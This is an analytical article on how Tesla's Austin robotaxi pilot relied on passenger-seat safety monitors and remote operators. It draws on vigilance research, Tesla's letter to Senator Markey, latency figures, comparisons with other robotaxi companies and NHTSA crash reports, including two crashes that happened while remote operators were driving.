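The monitor also had to be paying attention when something went wrong, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth was studying why radar operators missed signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which his subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step every second, and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. After that, their performance declined only slightly.

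A street in Austin is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, and a monitor can often see trouble developing, but a test with cars suggests that watching the road may not be enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its path, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one participants (28 percent) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it, even though reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits.

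Those drivers had seen the obstacle but didn't realize the car needed help, because half an hour of good driving had taught them to expect that it would cope. Tesla's monitors faced the same decision with fewer options. If they acted at the first sign of hesitation, they would have interrupted maneuvers the car could finish safely and risked a collision from behind, but waiting used up the distance they needed for stopping.

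Better software makes this harder, because the supervisor gets less practice. Hetzner reported on the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer project in which owners log each time they have to take over. With the customer software of the time, they recorded a critical takeover about every 340 miles. The project's host, Elias Martinez, thought the Austin cars performed similarly, although they probably ran a newer version. If he was right, and a monitor's car covered 85 miles in a shift of seven or eight hours, the monitor would face a critical moment in about one shift out of four. It could come at any point in those roughly 30 hours, and the monitor would have nothing serious to do the rest of the time.

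The monitors had advantages over the people in these studies. They were employees whose only task was to supervise, whereas the test-track participants were ordinary drivers trying out an unfamiliar system. Engadget noted that passengers had limited success chatting with their monitors, possibly because Tesla had told the monitors to concentrate. The hand on the door also suggests they were ready to act. But more than a quarter of the test-track participants crashed even though they had their hands on the wheel.

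### The dispute over the seat

Critics mostly accepted that Tesla needed someone in the car but objected to putting that person in the passenger seat. Electrek argued that a supervisor behind the wheel has every option a monitor has and several more, so Tesla's only reason for using the passenger seat was that it looked better on video. It pointed out that Tesla used safety drivers in California because state rules there did not allow the Austin arrangement, whereas Texas law did.

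The Autopian's *Why Are Tesla Robotaxi Safety Drivers Sitting In The Wrong Seat?* called the arrangement "pure theater" and observed that a driving instructor might sit in the same place. The comparison overstates how much control Tesla's monitors had. Instructors' cars commonly have a second brake pedal, and an instructor can reach over to correct the steering, whereas Tesla's monitors had a touchscreen and perhaps a button on the door.

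Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, made a similar case more carefully. In *Tesla is in the kiddie pool* (Ecarma, 2025), he said that Tesla was right to supervise its cars but had chosen a form of supervision "suited more for optics than for safety". He compared testing with a safety driver to climbing a mountain with a rope and harness, and running a true driverless service to climbing without them. A developer needs far more confidence in its system to run a driverless service, so in his view successful rides with a monitor aboard did not show that Tesla was ready to offer one.

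Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, was more concerned with what the monitor could do than with where the monitor sat. Before the launch, he wrote that Tesla had apparently been operating cars with someone in the passenger seat whose ability to control them was unclear. He held that, for safety purposes, a driverless service really launches when the company first takes the safety driver out of the car, because any driving mistake can then cause a crash. Whether Austin had reached that point in June 2025 depends on how reliably the monitors could stop the car in time. The recorded interventions suggest that they could prevent some collisions but could do nothing about other driving mistakes.

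The main reply to the critics is that companies normally test automated cars with an employee aboard. An article quoted in Angry Bear's *The robotaxis that aren't* (2025) acknowledged that every robotaxi company had done so, including during tests with passengers. It also noted that the Russian company Yandex had put its safety driver in the passenger seat in 2019. In Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, a self-described Tesla skeptic defended tests with safety drivers as a step toward full deployment, but warned that a car's performance with a safety driver does not necessarily predict its performance without one. Teslarati took the monitor's place in the passenger seat as a sign of Tesla's confidence. In its view, the company no longer thought it needed a driver behind the wheel but still wanted somebody in the car for incidents like the one with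 the UPS truck.

This is a good defense of having a monitor, but it doesn't explain why the monitor should sit on the right. A better argument is that the passenger seat makes the test more informative. Safety drivers tend to take over early, so the company often doesn't learn whether the car would have recovered. A person who can only stop the car has to let the software resolve more situations itself, as it did in the oncoming lane. Putting the monitor in the passenger seat also removes the risk that a startled employee will swerve into another vehicle. But passengers and other road users bear more risk while Tesla collects the information. Tesla could have reduced that risk by using a safety driver told to hold back, although even disciplined drivers find it hard not to intervene when they're at the wheel.

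A safety driver behind the wheel can also supervise badly. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a cell phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An alert monitor with a stop button would have been more useful than a distracted driver with full controls. But Tesla could have put its employees behind the wheel, and an alert employee there would have been better than either.

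The loss of safety is harder to estimate. Electrek later conceded that putting the monitor in the passenger seat had not added "a ton of risk" as long as the cars kept to surface streets and lower speeds. The stopping distances above support that for hazards straight ahead, but not for a car in the wrong lane or stuck in the middle of a turn.

### How the monitors moved and left

On 1 September 2025, the monitors moved to the driver's seat for highway trips. Higher speed is a good reason for the move, but a Texas law requiring state authorization to operate without a driver was also due to take effect that day, according to Koopman. Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody in the front seats in December, and on 22 January 2026 Musk announced the first robotaxi rides "with no safety monitor in the car". Elluswamy said these would be a few cars within a larger fleet that still had monitors,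 according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, described a video by Tegtmeyer that showed other Teslas following these cars. Tegtmeyer thought the following cars were there for "validation". SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* noted that neither Musk nor Tesla had explained their purpose, so it is unclear whether anyone in them could stop the robotaxi. Tesla removed the monitors slowly at first. By March, a volunteer-run tracker had counted at most eight cars without them, and only about four of the 37 robotaxis in Austin still seemed to be running that way, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. TechSpot reported that spring that most of roughly 50 cars still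 had someone in the passenger seat. By August, the monitors appeared to have gone, as none of 170 Austin rides over two weeks had one in crowdsourced data cited by Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Tesla had more than 200 cars operating without monitors across its cities in Texas and Florida.

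## The remote operators

Unlike the safety monitors, Tesla's remote operators could move a stopped car. They worked at desks and saw the road through the car's cameras, so riders could not film them the way they filmed the monitors. Tesla disclosed very little about what the operators could do until March 2026, nine months after the launch.

### What Tesla disclosed at the time

Tesla was hiring for a remote team in 2024. Electrek's *Tesla preps a remote control team for robotaxi* reproduced a job posting for a software engineer to work on the operators' software. Tesla wrote that it needed to "access and control" its robotaxis and humanoid robots remotely, and that operators would use a virtual-reality rig. The rig may have been mainly for the robots, since the posting covered both products and InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Hiring Humans To Control Its 'Self-Driving' Robotaxis* found another teleoperation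 job for the robot alone. But the word "control" suggests that Tesla wanted its staff to be able to drive the cars as well as advise them.

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, the analyst Emmanuel Rosner asked whether the Austin cars would have remote operators. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an executive, evidently Elluswamy, replied that someone would "unblock" a car that occasionally got stuck. He said remote support was "not going to be required for safe operation" and would only make the service more available.

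The purpose of remote help depends on how well the car handles its own failures. If a car that can't continue always stops somewhere harmless, an operator only improves availability by shortening the wait. But if the car sometimes stops somewhere dangerous, such as on a railroad crossing, the operator who moves it is also protecting the passengers.

A month later, Morgan Stanley's Tesla analyst, Adam Jonas, told clients after a meeting with the company to expect "plenty of tele ops to ensure safety levels", according to Electrek's *Tesla’s robotaxi fleet will be powered by ‘plenty of teleoperation’*. Electrek concluded that employees would supervise the cars remotely, much as owners supervise Full Self-Driving from the driver's seat. Jonas did not say that, and "tele ops" could equally mean people waiting for calls. Still, he was one of Tesla's strongest supporters on Wall Street and had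 no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the cars would depend on people.

Musk added that humans would monitor the cars but did not explain what they would do if they saw something wrong. Two days before the launch, a Reuters article in Claims Journal still described the operators' role as unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tesla executives had for years expected to use operators who could take over, for example if a robotaxi got stuck in a crowd of pedestrians. Tesla did not respond to the reporters' questions.

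In its *Information Request ID PE24031-02*, sent on 8 May 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla whether the company would supervise the cars in real time, whether it would use remote driving or remote assistance, and what limits it would place on remote control. The day after the launch, Tesla told NHTSA that its answers on robotaxi safety were confidential, according to a Reuters report in teiss' *US safety agency contacts Tesla on robotaxi issues seen in online videos*.

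On 1 July, NHTSA wrote again to arrange a ride in Austin and to ask about the remote operators, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Tesla replied at meetings with the agency and claimed confidentiality for its entire response. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) therefore records that no public version exists. NHTSA may have known by August 2025 how the remote operation worked, but the public did not.

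### Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked what their remote staff could do to a vehicle, how often they did it, where they worked, how the companies screened and trained them, and how long signals took to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Six of the companies had replied by 3 March. Tesla replied on 26 March in a letter signed by Karen Steakley, a director of public policy.

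Steakley answered ten of the 14 questions. She did not say how often remote staff helped, what the latency was, whether remote staff had played a part in any crashes, or what Tesla's internal policies were on matters such as staffing ratios and lost connections, explaining that fuller answers would reveal trade secrets. An answer about crashes would have been informative because Tesla was still redacting its crash reports at the time. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports that remote operators had already crashed at least two cars in Austin while driving them.

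Five days after Tesla's reply, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote operations. He granted that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and might be an important backup, but he complained that companies advertised their vehicles as fully autonomous while refusing to reveal how much people helped them.

Tesla's letter is the company's own account, and no outsider has audited it. It does, however, contain specific rules and numbers.

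### How a request for help works

Tesla's letter describes what should happen when a robotaxi's software can't find a way around an obstacle, such as cones that a road crew has put across the lane.

Tesla told Markey that it uses remote assistance only when the car's system or a rider requests it, so the software usually has to recognize that it has a problem. It will request help if the car stops at the cones, but nothing prompts it to if it mistakes the closed lane for an open one. Koopman warned Reuters before the launch that letting the car decide when to call for help doesn't guarantee that it will decide correctly. A rider can press "Support", but may not notice the mistake in time.

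The request then goes into a queue that operators watch, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to one of them. To connect, the operator must log in with a physical security device as well as the usual credentials. The car then exchanges video, audio, data about its condition and commands with the operator over an encrypted link. Tesla did not disclose how long a request typically waits.

If a rider asks for help, the operator can talk to them through the car's microphone and speakers. This may be enough if the rider has left a door open or wants to know why the car has stopped.

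If the car asks for help, the operator is responsible for what Tesla calls "safe trip progression". At the cones, the operator might look at the camera images and advise the car that it can use the other side of the street. Tesla also lets operators change the car's path themselves if necessary.

They can send discrete commands too, and Tesla listed four examples:

- A forward or reverse nudge moves the car a short distance at low speed, for example to give it room to turn around the cones.
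- A new destination or waypoint sends it by another street.
- A reboot restarts a system that has stopped working properly.
- A door command locks or unlocks the car.

A nudge is close to the boundary between assistance and driving. If the operator asks for two meters of reverse and the car's system checks for pedestrians as it moves, the system is still driving. If the car moves without checking, the operator has to watch for pedestrians. Tesla did not explain which happens.

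Tesla was also less clear than its competitors about whether its cars can reject a remote operator's advice. Waymo, Zoox and others explicitly told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars could reject unsafe advice. Markey's staff reported that every company had given this assurance, but Tesla's letter contains no such statement. Steakley wrote only that remote actions take place within a "safety envelope" and that some functions may be unavailable to the operator, depending on the car's situation. Tesla may have given a clearer answer in follow-up correspondence.

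If advice and commands both fail, the operator may drive the car. Tesla says the purpose is to move a vehicle out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field representative.

### The limits on remote driving

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a temporary last resort for rare cases, subject to these conditions:

- The operator has tried every other available kind of intervention.
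- The car is moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes control.
- The operator's first direct input comes while the car is stationary.
- The car's own system grants access.
- Software has checked the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle.
- The car travels no faster than 10 mph, with a limit on acceleration as well.

The 2 mph rule and the standstill rule don't quite match. The simplest reading that fits both is that an operator can take charge of a car that is still creeping forward but must let it stop before steering or accelerating. Either way, the rules prevent a remote operator from taking over a car at traffic speed, such as one heading for a red light at 30 mph.

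Because remote operators could drive a car only after it had nearly stopped, they were a poor substitute for a safety driver, whose most important job is to correct a moving car. The monitor could stop a moving car but could not drive it from the passenger seat. Together they could deal with many mistakes, but neither could steer a car back out of an oncoming lane at 25 mph.

Tesla did not reveal whether remote operators could also command a moving car to stop. The four commands in its letter are examples, so the full list may include a stop command. Such a command would be much less useful to an operator who connects only after a request than to a monitor already watching the road. Bonk reported that the monitors appeared to have left the Austin cars by August 2026. A passenger who saw danger ahead could press a button, but apparently no employee was sitting beside the controls.

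The health check and the need for the car's permission protect against an operator who takes over at the wrong moment or tries to drive a car with faulty brakes. But they create another gap, because a car that needs to be moved after a serious computer failure may be unable to grant access. The operator could try a reboot, and if that failed, Tesla would have to send somebody.

Tesla did not explain what a car does if the connection drops while an operator is driving it. The sensible response is to brake, and at the speed cap of 10 mph, a car braking hard on dry pavement stops in about 1.4 meters once the brakes come on.

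### The people at the desks

All the remote operators are Tesla employees in the United States, according to Tesla's letter. They work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, where the staff provide "an added layer of redundancy" for the Austin service. Markey had asked how many operators worked at each site, but Tesla gave only the locations.

Operators must have held a US driver's license for at least three years and keep a clean driving record. Tesla checks applicants' criminal and driving histories and requires them to pass a US Department of Transportation drug test. It retests operators at random, after accidents, when they return to duty and whenever a supervisor has reasonable grounds for suspicion. It prefers people who have ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience and know local driving laws.

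The operators train partly in a classroom and partly behind the wheel. They learn to read information about the car's condition and to choose the right command for each situation. Before they may help cars in service, they practice on simulated versions of real cases, and a team lead evaluates them before and after that practice. Tesla did not say how long the training takes. Motional, which does not let its remote staff drive, told Markey that its training lasts about 60 days.

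A typical Tesla operator's shift includes seven and a half hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Operators may work no more than five days in a row, and Tesla uses software to detect those who aren't paying attention. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work just under seven hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's hours are ordinary for the industry, although most of its competitors' remote staff never have to drive.

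Operators who wait for requests don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, as the monitors did. But when a request comes, they have to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images, without having seen how the car got there. An operator who joins after the car has stopped may not know that a cyclist has just passed behind it.

Tesla records everything operators do during a session. Trained leads review randomly chosen requests to judge whether the operator took the right action, and Tesla takes operators with knowledge gaps off active duty for coaching. It also audits selected sessions every week and examines the records after crashes. These practices are reasonable, but all of the reviewers work for Tesla.

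Tesla (2026) told California's public utilities regulator in a February filing that it keeps its operators in the United States because of their knowledge of local driving rules, better network connections, lower cybersecurity risks and "reliability for safety-critical interventions". It also described the work as sometimes time-sensitive. These descriptions are hard to reconcile with Elluswamy's statement that remote support would not be necessary for safety.

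The filing was partly an argument against Waymo, which employs remote staff in the Philippines, so Tesla had a reason to stress the importance of the job. When it wrote to Markey six weeks later, it was describing its own software's abilities and had a reason to play the job down. Both statements can be true if the car ordinarily drives safely on its own but an operator occasionally has to get it out of a dangerous place. In that case, remote help improves safety as well as availability.

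### How much of this applied in 2025

Steakley's description of Tesla's practice dates from March 2026, when some Austin cars had been running without monitors for two months. Some parts of it match what outsiders know about the summer of 2025, but no public evidence supports others.

Tesla had remote assistance at the launch. In an April 2025 post that NHTSA quoted, it announced that it was giving rides to employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to develop "remote assistance operations". Elluswamy's description of people who unblock stuck cars matches the purpose that Tesla gave Markey. At least one rider on the first day reported help from the remote team.

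Tesla also used remote driving during the pilot. In July 2025, after a monitor in Austin could not get a car to proceed, a remote operator took over and drove it into a metal fence at 8 mph, as Lambert reported from Tesla's crash data. That speed is consistent with a 10 mph cap, but a single crash doesn't prove that the cap was already in force, or that the operator had to begin from a standstill or pass the same checks.

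The monitor in this episode served as a human link between the car and the remote team, and Tesla left that link out of its letter. An employee in the car could tell the remote team about a problem they had just seen, which gave the operator more information than the car's request alone.

The least certain point is whether the operators only waited for requests. Musk had told investors in April that Tesla would watch the first cars carefully and pay "very close attention", according to Rev. Elluswamy's launch-day photograph of the command center appeared to show live video from the cars. With 10 to 20 cars on the road, Tesla could easily have assigned a person to each screen, and a cautious company might well have done so. But the photograph can't show whether the operators were responsible for stopping a car or only watched to see how the software was performing.

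Under the British definition, a person who watched a car in order to step in would be driving it remotely. Tesla's later rules would have prevented that person from steering a moving car, but not necessarily from sending a stop command.

The staffing rules for 2025 are also uncertain. Tesla could have introduced the backup team in Palo Alto, the current shift pattern or the weekly audits at any time before March 2026. Before the launch, NHTSA asked Tesla about the roles of remote staff, and Tesla's confidential answers may settle which rules applied.

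### Latency

Remote driving involves two delays. Video from the car takes time to reach the operator, who therefore sees where the car was a moment ago. The operator's command then takes time to travel back, and the car keeps moving during both delays.

The extra distance the car covers is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 mph, or about 4.5 meters per second, a total delay of 0.3 seconds adds 1.3 meters. At 40 mph, it adds 5.4 meters, which is more than the length of a Model Y. The table also gives the full stopping distance for a remote driver, assuming the same 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking at 7 meters per second squared as for the monitor.

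| Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 seconds | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 9.5 m |
| 40 mph | 5.4 m | 55 m |

At 40 mph, the delay accounts for only about a tenth of the stopping distance, and a slow human reaction matters more. But steering, unlike a single decision to brake, requires constant small corrections, and with a delay each one responds to a position the car has already left. An operator who sees the car drifting left and steers right may still be steering right after it has straightened out.

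Connections also vary from moment to moment. If the picture freezes for two seconds, a car at 10 mph travels about 9 meters before the operator sees anything new, and a car at 40 mph travels about 36 meters. Checking the connection before the drive can't rule out a freeze, so a low speed limit protects more dependably than a good average latency.

Tesla gave Senator Edward J. Markey no latency figure. Other companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, according to his office. May Mobility put its usual delay at 100 to 140 milliseconds and its worst case at 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the remote operator and 80 in the other direction, for a total of 380 milliseconds, during which a car going 10 mph travels 1.7 meters. These figures don't show how fast Tesla's connection is, but it would have to be unusually good to make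 remote driving safe at ordinary traffic speeds.

An operator's location affects latency less than one might expect. Waymo told Markey that its American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency, because the network route matters more than physical distance. Light in an optical fiber would cover the roughly 1,500 miles between Austin and Palo Alto in about 12 milliseconds, so an operator in California is not necessarily much slower than one in Texas. Longer routes do add delay, however. Waymo reported a median latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for its staff abroad, and Markey's office cited the difference as a reason to worry about overseas operations.

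These figures exclude the time a request waits in the queue and the time an operator needs to understand the scene. When an operator advises a stationary car, these times are usually much longer than the transmission delay.

### How other companies limit their remote staff

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff could drive a car in ordinary service.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency |
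|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car at 2 mph with a tool not yet used in service | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
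| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Suggest a path or assess a scene | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo is the most useful comparison because it also runs a large robotaxi service in Austin. In Waymo's letter to Markey, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that remote agents respond to specific requests rather than monitor cars, and return to a common pool between requests. He added that the car keeps driving or remains safely stopped while it waits, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

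When an agent suggests a path, the car decides whether and when to follow it. McNamara cited a video in which a Waymo car delays a suggested maneuver because it has detected a cyclist about to enter the path. The agent may have missed the cyclist or been looking at a picture a fraction of a second old, but the car checks the road again before it moves.

Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained agents in the United States move a car directly. It is for cars that have stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. An agent can make the car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

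Waymo's tool resembles Tesla's last resort but is much more limited. Tesla's operators can drive at up to 10 mph, compared with 2 mph for Waymo's, and can apparently steer freely. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 mph moves about 4.4 feet before a correction takes effect, which is more than the gap beside a car squeezing past a parked vehicle. At 2 mph, it moves less than a foot. Tesla's higher speed is useful for getting a car across an intersection or several hundred feet to a parking space, and Waymo's tool isn't suitable for either.

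Waymo's system has failed in other ways. According to Markey's office, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car was free to reject the advice, but a car requests advice when it is uncertain about the scene, and that uncertainty makes bad advice harder to detect.

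A shortage of agents can also bring cars to a halt. During a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars requested confirmation before crossing intersections with dead traffic lights. The staff couldn't handle all the requests, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. In its California filing, Tesla pointed out that its own ride-hailing cars had completed all their rides that day. But those cars had drivers behind the wheel, who could cross the intersections without remote confirmation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Tesla's Austin service, which has its own queue, would cope with a citywide failure.

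Waymo had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote program in 2025. The auditors examined training, daily operations, and whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Tesla mentioned only internal audits in its letter.

### Whether remote driving is a good idea

Direct control is most useful when the car's software misjudges the situation. If the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and stops the car, an operator with direct control can drive over the shadow. An adviser can only tell the software that the road is clear, and if the software can reject advice, the car may stay stopped. Letting the software reject advice protects passengers from careless operators, but it also means that correct advice can be rejected.

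Leaving a car stranded may be worse than driving it slowly by remote control. A car stuck in an intersection or on railroad tracks is in danger until it moves, and a field representative may take a long time to arrive. During the pilot, a monitor could also walk around to the driver's seat, but that put a person on foot in traffic. Waymo tacitly acknowledged that advice isn't always enough when it built its 2 mph tool.

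Most objections to remote driving concern driving at normal speed. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, told Reuters that the delay in the cellular signal makes remote driving "very risky", and Koopman called the technology inherently unreliable. Their warnings apply fully to a company that uses remote staff as backup drivers at traffic speed, as Reuters reported that Baidu had done in China. They apply less to Tesla's design, because the car has nearly stopped before the operator takes over, and if the connection drops at 10 mph, the car should need only a short distance to stop.

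But operators take over when the other options have failed, often with the car in an awkward place. They may have to steer between a truck and a parked car using only video of a scene they first saw a minute earlier. The 10 mph cap does more to limit the damage from a mistake than to prevent one. It is unclear whether the car still brakes for obstacles while an operator is driving. The July 2025 collision with the fence suggests that, at the time, it either didn't or didn't do so reliably.

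Remote control also creates a security risk. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's trucks do not permit remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither employees nor intruders can drive them from a distance. Tesla can't offer that guarantee, so it relies on encryption, strong authentication of its operators and a certified process for managing cybersecurity risks. The speed cap should also limit what an intruder could do with an operator's tools, if the car itself enforces the cap.

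Remote driving also raises a commercial objection. When Tesla advertised for its remote team, Electrek argued that teleoperation would let the company launch a service without first achieving a "superhuman" distance between interventions. This helps a company that wants to learn from a small fleet. But if people can drive its cars out of trouble, the company can also put less capable software on the road, and customers will see much the same service as long as enough operators are working.

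## What the crash reports show about monitors and remote operators

Tesla would not tell Senator Markey whether remote operators had played a part in any crashes, but a federal order already required it to report many of its robotaxi crashes. Its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. A safety monitor was in the car in all 17, and a remote operator was driving in two.

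### What Tesla had to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before the Austin launch. It applies to crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact to the end of the crash. Tesla has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company reports less serious crashes monthly.

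For less serious crashes, the reporting threshold depends on who hit whom. Tesla must report any damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. If another vehicle hit the Tesla, Tesla normally has to report the crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The reports may therefore exaggerate the share of minor collisions that the robotaxis caused.

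A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative (the company's written account of the crash). NHTSA told companies to bracket only the words that needed protection, but Tesla withheld every narrative in full. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated cars did this, and Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to assess its progress. As a result, outsiders could learn that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object at 8 mph, but not that a remote operator had been driving it.

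The narratives became public in May 2026, after Tesla filed new versions of its old reports. Tesla said in the new versions that it was only removing the confidentiality and not changing the facts. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of one of these federal records, has a submission date of March 2026, so Tesla may have dropped the redaction at about the time it wrote to Markey. Tesla's reason for dropping it is unknown.

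The narratives are still Tesla's own account. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it publishes what companies submit and that early reports may be incomplete. Tesla had to correct two of the 17 reports, which had wrongly listed an airbag deployment and a tow. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. The agency said in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it wanted to know whether any reports were still missing.

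### The 17 crashes

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) summarizes all 17 narratives. The table sorts them by who was driving and who hit whom, with the robotaxi's speed in parentheses.

| Who was driving | What happened | Crashes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's system | Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 | From behind: two SUVs (0 and 2 mph), a car (0), a truck (0), a motor scooter (0). From other directions: a pedicab (0), a city bus (0), a reversing car (6) |
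| The car's system | The robotaxi hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 | A metal chain (6 mph), a trailer hitch (18), a parked tow truck (4), an electrical pole (1), a curb while parking (2), a curb after a puncture (17) |
| The car's system | A dog ran into the robotaxi's path | 1 | Contact with the front bumper (27 mph) |
| A remote operator | The robotaxi hit an object | 2 | A metal fence (8 mph), a construction barricade (9) |

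The eight crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi reveal little about the human backup. In six of them, the robotaxi was stopped, usually at a red light or a stop sign. Even a safety driver could rarely have moved it out of the way.

The most serious injury came from one of these eight crashes. In July 2025, a robotaxi had stopped to yield in a right-turn lane and was moving forward at 2 mph when an SUV hit it from behind. The monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Fortune (2026) noted that Tesla had changed a July report, evidently the one on this crash, from property damage only to an injury with hospitalization. Electrek asked whether the robotaxi's caution had contributed. It may have, since a car that keeps stopping and starting is hard to drive behind, but the narrative doesn't include what the SUV's driver saw.

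In five of the six crashes with objects or parked vehicles, the software misjudged the space around the car or failed to detect something in it. One robotaxi reached a blocked alley and backed into a wooden pole. Another clipped a trailer hitch sticking out into a residential street.

In the puncture case, a rear tire failed on uneven pavement. The car slowed and began to pull over, but the damaged tire hit a curb. Tesla called the car's response a "minimal risk condition maneuver", an engineering term for bringing a car to a safe stop. This is the only one of the 17 narratives in which Tesla describes the car performing such a maneuver on its own.

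The software also reacted to the dog, which ran into an intersection as the robotaxi approached a green light. The car slowed and steered left. Its bumper still pushed the dog toward the path of a van, and the dog then ran away.

### What the monitors did

For the 15 crashes in which the car's system was driving, Tesla recorded that a monitor was present but little else about the monitor. None of the narratives, as Alvarez and Electrek reproduce them, mentions a monitor noticing the hazard or using a stop control. They therefore don't show whether a monitor did nothing or pressed "Stop in Lane" too late.

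At 4 mph, a monitor who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop a car in about 3 meters, so there was probably enough room to stop before the parked tow truck. Judging whether the left mirror would clear the truck was harder, because the monitor sat in the passenger seat, on the opposite side of the car. The robotaxi that backed into the pole at 1 mph could have stopped in less than a meter, but the monitor would have had to be looking behind the car or at a camera image.

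These explanations are inferences, but they suggest that even a monitor who reacts quickly might not prevent some crashes. From the passenger seat, a red light or a train is much easier to recognize than a gap that is two inches too narrow. Stopping at every tight gap would also have left the cars blocking streets, so a sensible monitor might let the software proceed and accept an occasional scrape.

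Only in the two remote-driving crashes did Tesla record something the monitor did beforehand. Both times, the monitor asked for help.

### The fence and the barricade

The first remote-driving crash happened in July 2025, within about six weeks of the launch. A robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and was not moving forward, so the monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, sped up and turned left toward the opposite side of the street. The car went up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

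Tesla classified the result as a minor injury without hospitalization. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* identifies the injured person as the monitor, which makes sense because the car had no passengers.

In the second crash, in January 2026, a robotaxi was going straight along a street when the monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped and continued straight ahead. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping its front-left fender and tire. Nobody was hurt, and again there were no passengers. Tesla's report gives the weather as clear and the time as 03:44, so the operator was presumably looking at camera images of a dark street.

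Both crashes are consistent with the rules that Tesla later described to Markey, under which an operator starts from a standstill and drives at no more than 10 mph. If that cap was already in force, it limited the damage, but the operators were driving close to it. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times as much kinetic energy as one at 2 mph, the limit on Waymo's unused recovery tool. At 9 mph, a car also travels 4 meters every second, so an operator has little time to correct a mistake beside a barricade.

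### Why two people did not prevent the crashes

Tesla did not give a cause for either crash, so any explanation is an inference. The contact at the car's front-left corner in the January crash suggests that the operator misjudged the car's width or its position in the lane. The July error was much larger, and the operator may have misunderstood the layout of the street, steered in response to a delayed picture or accelerated too hard. Tesla has not published the video or the latency, and either might help to narrow down the explanation.

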